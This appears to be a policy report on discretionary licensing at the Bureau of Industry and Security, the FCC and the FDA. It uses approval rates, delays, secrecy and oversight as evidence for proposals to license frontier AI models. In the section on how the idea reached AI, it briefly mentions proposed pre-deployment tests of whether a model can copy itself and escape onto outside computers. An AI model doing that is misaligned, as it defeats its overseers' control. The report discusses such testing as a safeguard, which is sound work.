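# Discretionary Licensing and Frontier AI: The Record of Export Control, Spectrum and Drug Approval

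## What is a discretionary licence, and how is one decided?

Governments forbid some activities until an official gives permission, called a licence. In the United States, a company needs this permission to ship certain advanced computer chips to China, run a television station or put a new drug on the market. A licence is discretionary when the official may grant it, refuse it or attach conditions by judging the individual case rather than simply applying a fixed test.

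Three federal agencies have run large licensing systems for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods and technology with both civil and military uses. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses use of the radio spectrum, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone sells it. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some AI executives have proposed a similar system for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest existing capability. In 2026, the US government began to restrict the release of some of these models. The older systems are relevant to that debate because they provide a long record of decisions by officials who held the same kind of power.

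### Licences, rules, registration and liability

Suppose a government wants to keep powerful chips away from a foreign army. It could set a fixed rule that bans exports to that country of any chip above a stated speed. An exporter could then tell whether a sale was allowed without asking anybody, and two exporters with the same chip would get the same answer. But the rule would stop the sale of a fast chip to a hospital and allow the sale of a slightly slower one to a weapons laboratory. Officials who review exports case by case can tell those two buyers apart. However, the exporter cannot know the decision in advance, and it depends partly on who is deciding and what that person believes about the buyer.

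A registration duty is lighter than either. The firm must tell the government what it is doing and hand over information, but it may go ahead without waiting for approval. Liability is lighter still at the outset, because the firm may act as it likes and a court makes it pay if harm follows. Liability works tolerably when money can repair the harm and the defendant has enough to pay. Under a licence, unlike the other three arrangements, the firm may not go ahead if the official never replies.

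Actual regimes mix these. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on chip sales to China and Macau, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sets numerical limits on total processing performance (roughly, how much calculation a chip does per second, adjusted for the precision of the numbers) and memory bandwidth. If a chip exceeds either limit, reviewers apply a presumption of denial, which the applicant must persuade them to overcome. A chip below both, such as Nvidia's H200, can qualify for case-by-case review, in which reviewers presume neither approval nor denial. To get that review, the exporter must also certify, among other things, that the sales will not delay orders from American customers and that it will ship no more than half as much to China and Macau as it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory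 must test the chips. An exporter that meets every condition is still guaranteed only a review, not a licence, under what BIS called a "discretionary case-by-case licensing policy".

### Confining, structuring and checking discretion

The usual vocabulary for this subject comes from *Discretionary Justice* (1969), a book by Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law. Davis wrote that an officer has discretion whenever the limits on the officer's power leave a choice between courses of action, including doing nothing. The law professor Remington, in a review also titled *Discretionary Justice*, described Davis's picture as a scale from the rule of law to total discretion, with a best point for each kind of government decision.

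Davis wanted officials to lose the discretion they did not need, and he argued that lawmakers and agencies should confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion means setting its outer limits, chiefly through rules. Structuring it means controlling how officials choose within those limits, through open proceedings, published policies, stated reasons and attention to earlier decisions. Checking it means having a superior, another agency or a court review the result. In the chip rule, the performance limits confine discretion and the certifications structure it. Other government departments provide the check, because they see most of the sensitive applications before BIS decides them.

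Davis expected the worst injustice at the discretionary end of the scale, where emotion and political favouritism can most affect decisions. He worried more about police, prosecutors and parole boards than about big economic regulators like the FCC, where he thought the quality of justice was usually fairly high. The sociologist Reiss (1970), in *Culp: Discretionary Justice*, was unconvinced by Davis's method. He complained that Davis offered no evidence that unstructured discretion had caused injustice, no before-and-after studies of his remedies, and no way of finding the best point on the scale. Reiss guessed that openness protects people more than rules or review do, but is also the easiest safeguard for officials to subvert, because they can move the real business into private conferences. He also suspected that more rules can create more openings for arbitrary choice. These objections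 have force. An agency's written procedures are weak evidence of how it treats applicants, which has to be judged from its decisions.

Davis most favoured rule-making with public participation, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes comments before the rule binds anyone. Export control largely does not use this process. Congress exempted BIS from the ordinary notice-and-comment requirements, and the January 2026 chip rule took effect the day it was published.

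### An export application at BIS

A chip maker that wants a licence to sell to a data centre abroad applies electronically to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Part 750*, the section of the export regulations on processing applications, sets the timetable, which starts when BIS registers the application. Within 9 days, BIS must ask for missing information, return the application because the sale needs no licence, approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, or refer it to other departments. Reviewers consider the item, its intended use and the reliability of every party to the sale. They may use intelligence reports to judge that reliability.

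The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, though they can waive that right for routine types. They have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation it relies on. If a department sends no recommendation in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the case climbs a ladder of committees:

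| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial review | BIS | 9 days |
| Recommendations | Defense, Energy, State | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, after hearing the departments | 14 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal to the President |

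The periods add up to 90 days, which is also the overall limit for BIS to resolve an application or refer it to the President. The departments bring the appeals, and each higher level requires the signature of a more senior official. Only the head of a department can take a dispute to the Review Board or the President.

The 90-day clock stops while BIS waits for answers from the applicant, checks the foreign buyer, seeks assurances from another government or notifies Congress, so an applicant can wait longer than 90 days. If BIS cannot get a serious defect corrected, it returns the application without action, which is neither approval nor denial, and a resubmission starts again at day one. For *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 mostly large technology exporters in early 2026. More than half of the respondents put their average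 wait at over 180 days, though trade associations circulated the questionnaire, so firms with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Several respondents believed that applications for China were being held at the last stage until BIS's leadership settled its policy. The regulations do not list waiting for a policy decision as a reason to stop the clock.

A refusal begins with a letter of intent to deny. BIS must name the legal basis and any changes that would lead it to reconsider, but it explains the specific considerations only as far as national security and foreign policy permit. The applicant has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS tells the applicant otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. Even after approval, BIS may revoke any licence without notice.

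Review by other departments has gaps. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS did not give the reviewing departments ready access to all the relevant information, which is spread across several classified and unclassified systems. Officials in those departments also told the auditors that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or clashed with standard terms.

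An exporter can usually find out whether it needs a licence from published lists of controlled goods and restricted buyers. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose the requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed letter", which is normally not public. According to BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), the letter identifies the items or activities that now need a licence, the policy BIS will use to judge applications, and how to apply. A company that ignores it faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as one that breaks a published rule. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before the general chip rule of that October, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). A lawyer quoted there objected that the items in these letters were not on the control list and that treatment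 was unequal. In Davis's terms, the letter does the opposite of confining discretion, because officials decide whether to grant a licence and also decide, privately, who must apply for one. The letter lets BIS act on a new danger before it has drafted a rule, and without alerting every buyer who might rush to stock up.

### A station licence at the FCC

The FCC applies a much vaguer standard. Under the Communications Act of 1934, it grants a licence if doing so would serve "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". Congress did not define the phrase, and in 1943 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that it was too vague to be law. An applicant for a broadcast station files details of its ownership, finances and engineering plans. The FCC gives public notice of the application, and rivals, listeners and other interested parties may file a petition to deny. If the filings raise a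 substantial question of fact, or if the agency cannot find that a grant would serve the public interest, it must hold a hearing. Otherwise it grants the licence. The commissioners delegate most applications to staff bureaus, and a losing party can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court.

Two well-qualified applicants for spectrum may want a licence that only one can have, because two stations on the same channel in one city would interfere with each other. Such conflicts are rare in export control and drug approval. In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the FCC could not grant one of two conflicting applications before hearing the other. For decades afterwards, the FCC chose among rivals in comparative hearings, weighing merits such as local ownership and broadcasting experience. Congress authorised auctions in 1993 and extended them to most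 commercial broadcast licences in 1997. Most contested licences now go to the highest bidder, who must still qualify.

The FCC still has some discretion after it grants a licence. A broadcast licence lasts up to eight years. Since 1996 the FCC has had to renew it if the station has served the public interest and has committed no serious violations or pattern of abuse. It may not compare the incumbent with a potential replacement. The FCC has more discretion over transfers. Nobody may sell a licence, or buy control of a company that holds one, until the FCC finds that the sale serves the public interest. A merger between two media companies therefore needs the FCC's consent even when antitrust officials have already examined it, and the agency can ask for conditions. Its 180-day timetable for these reviews is informal.

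### A new drug at the FDA

Drug approval comes with far more evidence. Carpenter (2024), a political scientist who has long written about the FDA, calls the arrangement "approval regulation" in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. This means that the regulator both requires the firm to run experiments before marketing a product and uses the data to decide whether the firm may market it. A veto alone would not qualify, since many governments demand a fee or a form before a business may open.

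After laboratory and animal tests, a company that wants to try a new molecule in people files an investigational application. The company may start trials 30 days later, without explicit approval, unless the FDA orders a hold. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, generally in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA sees the trials and their results at roughly the same time as the company, but in less detail.

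The company then submits a new drug application, which contains trial results, manufacturing data and proposed labelling. By law, the company must show that the drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. Companies pay fees towards the cost of review, and in return the FDA commits to time goals. For a wholly new molecule, the goal is to complete a standard review within 10 months after those 60 days, or a priority review within 6 months. If the FDA misses a goal, the company still cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

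In difficult cases the FDA convenes an advisory committee of outside specialists, which normally discusses the drug in public and votes. The vote does not bind the agency. At the end of its review, the FDA sends the company either an approval or a complete response letter, which explains why it cannot approve the application in its present form. The company may fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw, or ask for a hearing. After approval, the FDA can require further trials and label changes, or take the drug off the market.

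Carpenter points out that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable firm depends on future approvals and has good reason to behave well in front of the regulator. The same dependence can make a firm reluctant to challenge an official it will meet again. This dependence exists wherever a company needs repeated licences.

### How the idea reached AI

Proposals for an "FDA for algorithms" go back at least to 2017, but the idea became prominent on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a U.S. Senate subcommittee (*Senate Hearing 118-037*). Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were in charge. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, including tests of whether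 a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent auditors would check the results. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, asked for a safety review like the FDA's, in which the developer must show why the benefits outweigh the harms.

Altman and Marcus both asked for licensing, but their schemes sit at different points on Davis's scale. Altman's tests come close to a fixed rule, if the agency can write good ones in advance. Marcus's weighing of benefits against harms is fully discretionary. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, and did not want to delay action on present risks while Congress debated a new agency. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked whether the licensing scheme would resemble the FCC, Altman did not name a model, but said that current systems did not need such a scheme and that future, far more powerful ones would. Kennedy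 also asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it. Altman, a future applicant under the scheme, said he loved his current job and offered to recommend people who would be qualified.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the fuller argument two months later in *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose many contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and escape notice. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use. And models spread quickly, so others may get hold of one without its safeguards. Together, these reasons favour acting before release. A lawsuit comes too late if the harm is a catastrophe, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

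Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration and reporting so that government could see what developers were doing. Licensing was a separate option for making developers comply, and it would cover deployment and possibly development. They warned that a regime could stifle innovation or move too slowly for the technology. They also conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for use in regulation. That is a serious gap in a licensing system, because someone must then decide which developers need permission. BIS's letters are one example of how officials can make that decision. Altman's position had changed by May 2025. Fortune (2025) contrasted his earlier testimony with a new appearance before the Senate, at which he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

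### Four measures

Carpenter complained that discussion of an FDA for AI had relied on vague metaphors. A comparison needs features that readers can look up in each system, and this report uses four: approval rate, visibility, influence and consistency.

The approval rate is the share of applications that are approved, and it means little unless we also know how long the decisions took. It also leaves out everyone who never applied. When BIS moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when denial is not the default. Applications that BIS returns without action, and drugs that receive a complete response letter, are neither approved nor finally refused, so the rate depends on how they are counted.

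Visibility is how much an outsider, such as a competitor, a reporter or a member of Congress, can learn about an application, the decision and the reasons for it. It varies a good deal even within one government. An FDA advisory committee usually debates in public, while an is-informed letter goes only to its recipient.

Influence over licensing decisions can run in two directions. In regulatory capture, the industry itself steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In political leverage, officeholders use their power over licences to extract payment, loyalty or favourable conduct from applicants. A remedy for one may worsen the other. For instance, if Congress shields an agency from politicians, the agency may hear only from the firms it regulates.

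Consistency is the degree to which similar applications get similar decisions. Davis regarded unexplained differences in treatment as unjust in themselves, whatever the merits of each decision. Consistency is the hardest of the four to measure, because no two applications are identical and an official can nearly always point to some difference. The strongest evidence comes from situations close to an experiment, where different reviewers handled comparable cases or one agency answered the same question differently a few years apart.

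## How often do the agencies say yes, and how long do they take?

All three agencies approve most of the applications they decide, but the rate depends on which applications we count. The most recent full breakdown for export licences is in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. That year BIS processed 37,943 applications. It approved 32,365, returned 4,998 without action and denied 580. The approval rate was therefore 85.3% of all applications processed, or 98.2% if we leave out the returned applications, which BIS neither approved nor denied.

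The better figure depends on why BIS returned the applications. An exporter whose sale needed no licence could ship at once, while one whose application had an uncorrected defect could not ship. BIS counts both outcomes in the same total, so the published totals give only a range for the share of applications that ended with the exporter free to ship. That share was 85.3% if all 4,998 returned applications were for sales that needed a licence, and 98.5% if none were.

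Export applications for China are less likely to be approved, though the official counts are older. Shepardson (2023) reported for Reuters that, according to a Commerce Department official's testimony, BIS reviewed 5,064 applications for China in 2022 and denied or returned about 26% of them. Shepardson also reported that the head of BIS had put the share at 30.1% for fiscal year 2022 a few months earlier. The two officials probably counted different twelve-month periods.

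The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warned that approval rates can mislead when they leave out some applications. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2022 that the government approved almost all requests to export technology to China. CSET found that this was true for 2018 to 2022 only if returned applications were excluded. Including them cut the average approval rate from about 93% to 73%.

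CSET also objected that BIS does not break down its licensing data by how sensitive the goods are, so a licence for a trivial component counts as much as one for a chip-making machine. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed 12,328 applications for a category of military goods, mostly aircraft and their parts, and approved 92% of them. The top buyers were Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. Applications like these raise the overall approval rate but are weak evidence of how BIS treats a difficult case.

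### The Entity List

Many of the difficult cases involve the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and people that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. An exporter generally needs a licence to send them anything that the export regulations cover. Reuters' *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023) summarised figures that a House committee released on listed Chinese companies for the first three months of 2022. The table shows these figures alongside the totals for fiscal 2023 and those that BIS reported for fiscal 2002.

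| Applications | Processed | Approved | Returned | Denied | Approval rate, counting returns | Approval rate, ignoring returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, fiscal 2002 | 10,767 | 8,735 | 1,826 | 206 | 81% | 98% |
| All, fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 32,365 | 4,998 | 580 | 85% | 98% |
| Listed Chinese companies, January to March 2022 | 242 | 192 | 31 | 19 | 79% | 91% |

Michael McCaul, the committee's Republican chairman, complained that BIS had denied only 8% of the applications for listed companies. That was accurate, but BIS had returned another 13% without action. BIS defended its record in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), saying that the licences mainly covered low-technology and other items that posed no significant security concern, and that a listed company was sometimes only an intermediary in the sale. However, the committee's chart showed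 that 115 of the 192 approved licences included controlled technology.

Under the second Trump administration, BIS took up McCaul's complaint itself, accusing the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications in its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. It said the Biden administration had granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the telecoms company Huawei and the chip maker SMIC. BIS granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025, for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries.

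The comparison is between four years and nine months, but 2,100 licences in four years is nearly 400 every nine months, so the fall is still very large. BIS does not say how many applications for listed companies it received, denied or returned in 2025. It could have granted 16 licences while refusing hundreds of applications, while leaving hundreds unanswered, or because exporters had given up applying. The comparison also excludes sales to Chinese companies that are not on the list, including sales of Nvidia chips.

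BIS also leaves out where the earlier approvals came from. Its *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024), published under Biden, attributed many of them to review policies for Huawei and SMIC that officials had set in 2019 and 2020, during Trump's first term. Most listed companies face a presumption of denial, but these two had a more complex policy with case-by-case review. In August 2020 the government also extended the licence requirement for Huawei to many foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Suppliers then needed permission to send Huawei items such as office furniture, exercise equipment and touchscreen sensors, and BIS approved some of these.

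From 2018 to 2023, BIS and the other departments reviewed 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese companies and approved 2,641, or 67%. The approved licences had a stated value of $335 billion, compared with $545 billion for those that BIS denied, revoked or returned, so the approval rate by value was 38%. These values are exporters' estimates of what they might ship, typically over four years, and BIS says that exporters leave many licences partly unused.

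### Drugs and broadcast stations

Drug companies can resubmit an application after the FDA refuses it, so the agency has a first-round approval rate and an eventual one. Sacks, Shamsuddin, Yasinskaya and colleagues (2014), all FDA staff, calculated both in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs*. They followed 302 applications for wholly new drugs first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them, or half, in the first round. It approved another 71 after the companies resubmitted, for an eventual rate of 73.5%. For those 71 drugs, the median delay between the first refusal and approval was 435 days. Common problems included uncertainty about the right dose and trials that measured the wrong outcome.

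The FDA's own yearly summaries give a higher first-round approval rate, but they leave out drugs that never won approval. For 2024, the agency reported that it had approved about three quarters of that year's new drugs in the first round. Calculating the rate the same way for the 2000 to 2012 applications would raise it from 50% to 68%.

The FCC rarely refuses to renew a broadcast licence. Abel, Clift and Weiss (1970), in *Station License Revocations and Denials of Renewal, 1934–1969*, and Weiss, Ostroff and Clift, in a 1980 sequel, together counted about 140 cases between 1934 and 1978 in which the FCC revoked a licence or refused to renew it. Stations had to renew at least every three years in that period, so the FCC must have handled tens of thousands of renewals and granted well over 99% of them. Congress has since lengthened the licence term and barred the FCC from comparing an incumbent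 with a challenger, and both changes make refusal even less likely. Although the public-interest standard is vague, renewing a broadcast licence is more like meeting a registration duty than applying for approval of a new drug.

### Why a high rate does not prove laxity

An approval rate above 90% does not prove that officials approve applications without scrutiny, though critics often treat it as proof, because firms decide whether to apply partly by guessing the answer. Suppose 100 firms want to export to one country, and 40 of them have suspicious customers. A strict agency would refuse all 40. Because its policy is well known, only five of those firms apply along with the other 60, and the agency approves 60 of 65 applications, or 92%. A lax agency with an unpredictable policy would refuse only the ten worst cases. All 100 firms apply, and it approves 90%, a lower rate than the strict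 agency's.

This probably happens in export control. BIS publishes its review policy for each listed company, and it told Congress that exporters therefore generally submit applications that are likely to succeed. Export lawyers agree, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024). BIS assumed the same behaviour when it forecast more applications under its 2026 chip rule.

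Selection is even stronger for drugs, because years of trials come before the application. *Clinical Development Success Rates for Investigational Drugs* (Hay et al., 2014) estimates that about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Companies abandon most of the others before applying for FDA approval.

Other applicants withdraw when they expect a refusal. In July 2018 the FCC ordered a hearing on Sinclair's proposed purchase of Tribune Media, another owner of television stations. Tribune called off the deal the next month, so the FCC never issued a refusal.

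The agencies can also attach conditions to an approval. The FDA may approve a drug for fewer patients than the company wanted or require more trials. The FCC may renew a station's licence for a shorter term. BIS can approve a sale after removing a listed company from the licence, or limit what the buyer may do with the goods. Officials at the departments that review export applications told the GAO that they put considerable effort into drafting such conditions, especially for technology going to China, and regard them as critical to security. An approval with strict conditions may restrict a firm nearly as much as a refusal, but BIS's totals do not distinguish it from an unconditional approval. The approval rate also does not show whether conditions were removed. The Defense Department said that BIS had dropped agreed conditions from seven licences. BIS acknowledged doing so in five, and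 said that those conditions only repeated the exporter's assurances or did not apply to the sale.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether BIS is strict; answering that requires examining individual decisions. The Commerce Department's Inspector General did this for China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. The auditors reviewed 76 of the 17,801 applications for China that BIS had approved over five years, and judged that licensing officers had done enough to reduce the risk of improper approvals. This is mildly reassuring about procedure, but the sample was small, and officers can correctly follow a policy that is too generous.

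Few applications led to disputes between departments. In fiscal 2023 the Operating Committee, which hears disagreements first, reviewed 614 cases, fewer than 2% of the applications BIS processed. Only 45 went to a higher level. Most applications may have been easy to decide, or the reviewing departments may not have known enough to object. They complained to the GAO about poor access to information.

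### Delay as an unrecorded refusal

If an exporter's customer needs a machine by June and BIS has not replied by then, the customer buys elsewhere and the exporter drops the application, but no denial appears in the statistics. Delay at the FCC can have the same effect. In February 2023, FCC staff sent the investment firm Standard General's purchase of the broadcaster Tegna to a hearing. The buyer's financing expired in May, and the deal collapsed without the commissioners voting on its merits.

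BIS says it processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took an average of 62 days, up from 60 in 2024. The average for fiscal 2023 was 38 days. BIS points out that 62 days is well below the legal limit of 90 and close to the 2024 average, even though a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews at the end of 2025.

Part of that defence is sound. The average had already risen from 38 days in 2023 to 60 in 2024, under Biden. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, blamed the bureau's present leadership for the increase from 38 to 62 days in a letter published by the committee (2026). Staffing may explain some of the slowdown. The GAO found that the number of applications BIS processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, while funded positions in the part of the bureau that handles licensing went from 217 in 2013 to 218 in 2024.

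Comparing the average with the 90-day limit is much less convincing, because the limit applies to each application. If BIS decided four applications in five after 30 days and the fifth after 190 days, the average would be 62 days, but a fifth of applicants would have waited more than twice the limit. The average also excludes pending applications, however long they have waited. An agency that decided its easy cases and set aside the hard ones could report a falling average while its backlog grew.

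There is evidence that BIS set cases aside. In early 2025 its online tracking system listed some applications as "Hold Without Action", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses but Shaken by Turnover* (2025). By the start of March, BIS had sent some of these on to other departments. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report in Transport Topics, described a months-long pause that began soon after the new administration took office. Bloomberg's sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had since insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that he had told staff there was no pause. A person familiar with the bureau's operations disputed parts of this account and denied that tighter control by senior officials had caused a backlog.

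In the same Bloomberg report, two people familiar with the data said that the number of licences BIS processed fell by about 25% in 2025, and the person defending the bureau replied that applications had fallen by 15%. If both figures are right, and BIS had kept pace with applications in 2024, the queue grew in 2025. In July 2026 Warren asked BIS how many applications it had received and how many it had processed. The answers would show whether the queue grew. Even if applications did fall, BIS could be partly responsible, because long delays can discourage firms from applying.

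Exporters describe much longer waits than BIS does. In the CSIS survey of 31 firms, more than half put their average wait above 180 days, and a third reported averages of 300 days or more. Only 22% said their average was within the legal limit. The 20 firms that listed China as a primary market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 days for seven others. More than half said they had lost business because of delays.

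The US-China Business Council, a trade group for American companies that do business in China, ran its own survey in July 2026 and also received 31 responses. Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* reported that 66% of the companies had been waiting at least three months for licences, and 31% had been waiting one to two years. Most said that comparable applications had taken one to three months before the current administration. A large majority said that foreign suppliers sold comparable products, so a delay could make an American firm lose the sale without keeping the technology from China.

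These surveys deserve some caution because neither drew a random sample and all the respondents would gain from faster approvals. About two-thirds of the CSIS firms were in the semiconductor industry. Associations that lobby on export rules passed the CSIS questionnaire to their members, though CSIS says they did not pay for the research or influence its conclusions. The Council's 66% also includes any company with a single stuck application, even if 50 others were approved promptly.

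Still, the surveys and the official average can both be right. According to CSET, China accounted for almost 12% of export applications in fiscal 2022 but about 61% of their value, and a China case already took about 77 days, compared with 40 for the average application. The official 62-day average mostly reflects routine trade, while the surveys cover a small number of applications, many of them for chips and for China, where officials have the most discretion and the most money is at stake. For those exporters, waits of half a year or more appear to be normal.

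### Does slow drug approval cost lives?

Of the three fields, drug approval has the longest-running debate about the harm caused by delay. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within a set period. That year, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended automatic approval, so companies had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it.

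The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the 1962 law's effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old law. They actually introduced less than half that number. Peltzman then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and subtracted the money that the law saved them on useless ones. The estimated savings were small, because there was little sign that many ineffective drugs had sold well for long before 1962. Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

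Later critics of the FDA measure the loss in lives. If a drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, each year of review leads to 10,000 preventable deaths. They add that officials have a reason to be too slow. When the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but the families of people who die waiting for a good drug seldom know it existed.

The main criticism of Peltzman is that he overstated the law's harm and understated its benefits. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it also fell in other countries. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain.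 Something other than American law therefore caused much of the decline, though the steeper fall in the United States suggests that regulation did real harm.

Peltzman's low estimate of the benefits looks weaker, because it relied on doctors and patients finding out fairly quickly which drugs did not work. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, and many of them had been on sale for years. Faster approval abroad also harmed some patients. The FDA never approved the heart drug practolol, but British patients could take it from 1970, years before doctors discovered that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen.

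Delaying a drug's approval leads to deaths when the drug is good, and prevents them when the drug is harmful or would displace a better treatment. The right amount of caution depends on what happens to patients while they wait. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a useful one for individual diseases. They concluded that the FDA's usual statistical standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, and if anything slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

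## What can outsiders find out about the decisions?

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat could question the FDA's caution because the agency's standard of evidence and its reviews of approved drugs are public. Outsiders could not run a similar study of export licences, because federal law keeps nearly everything about an individual application secret. Anyone can read most applications to the FCC and object to them.

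### Secrecy in export control

BIS gets its licensing powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1761(h) of that Act requires BIS to withhold from the public whatever applicants submit, or BIS obtains, in connection with a licence application, unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that releasing it is in the national interest. The text in the U.S. Code lists the protected material as the application, the licence, the decision and "information pertaining thereto".

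The clause also blocks requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. ProPublica's *50 USC App 2411(c)(1)*, an entry in a collection of laws that agencies have cited when refusing FOIA requests, reproduces an earlier version of the clause from the 1979 export law. FOIA already has exceptions for trade secrets and classified papers, but an agency must show that a record qualifies for them. Under the clause, BIS only has to show that the record relates to an application. The clause also has no time limit, so it protects a ten-year-old licence for aircraft parts as fully as a pending application for AI chips.

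Section 1762 exempts BIS's work under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions. The exemption removes the duty to take public comment on draft rules. It also removes a general duty to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, although BIS's own regulations partly restore it. Most importantly, it removes the ordinary right to have a court decide whether an agency acted arbitrarily or without enough evidence. The main exception is for civil penalties, where the accused company gets a formal hearing.

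A rejected exporter can still appeal within BIS. A court can also hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their legal powers, but such claims are very hard to win. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued after the government put it on the Entity List. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that ordinary judicial review was unavailable and that the company was unlikely to show that officials had plainly exceeded their powers.

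The lack of court review affects what outsiders can learn about export licensing decisions, as well as the fairness of those decisions. When an agency defends a decision in court, it normally has to produce the record behind it, and the judge writes an opinion that later applicants can read. Export licensing has produced few such records or opinions.

As a result, outsiders often learn what BIS has done from the companies it regulates. In August 2022, for example, Nvidia disclosed in a filing to investors that the government had told it to get licences before selling its most powerful chips to China. A listed company must tell investors about events that seriously affect its finances. A small private exporter has no such duty, so if it receives an is-informed letter, the public may never hear of the letter.

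### What Congress can see

If the chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee asks for anything BIS has obtained under the export regulations, including licence applications, BIS must provide it. But committee members may not disclose information that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. GAO auditors may pass such information only to Congress.

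Senator Warren used this right in July 2026 to demand documents about a possible gap in the chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee. Under one BIS rule, chip factories must presume that the advanced chips they export need a licence. That rule depends on a worldwide licence requirement in a second rule, which BIS had said it would rescind and not enforce. Warren complained that Kessler, the head of BIS, had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. Even a senator on the responsible committee could not tell from the published rules which exports needed a licence in practice.

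Before 2025, the 2018 Act already required a yearly report to Congress, with licence processing times and a summary of approved applications involving "proscribed persons". It did not require a matching summary of refusals. In August 2025 President Trump signed the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which requires much more detail. Every year, BIS must send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee a list of certain applications, giving for each one:

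- the applicant's name
- a short description of the item and its control classification
- the buyer's name and location
- the estimated value
- the decision
- the date the applicant submitted it.

The report must also cover officials' checks on how foreign buyers use the goods. The first report was due in August 2026.

The law applies only when the buyer is in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, and is on either the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a separate BIS list of companies with military ties. A Chinese data-centre operator on neither list falls outside the law, however many chips it buys.

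The public cannot read the entries for individual applications because Congress placed them under the confidentiality clause of the 2018 Act. The clause does not protect the report's totals, but Congress did not require BIS to publish them.

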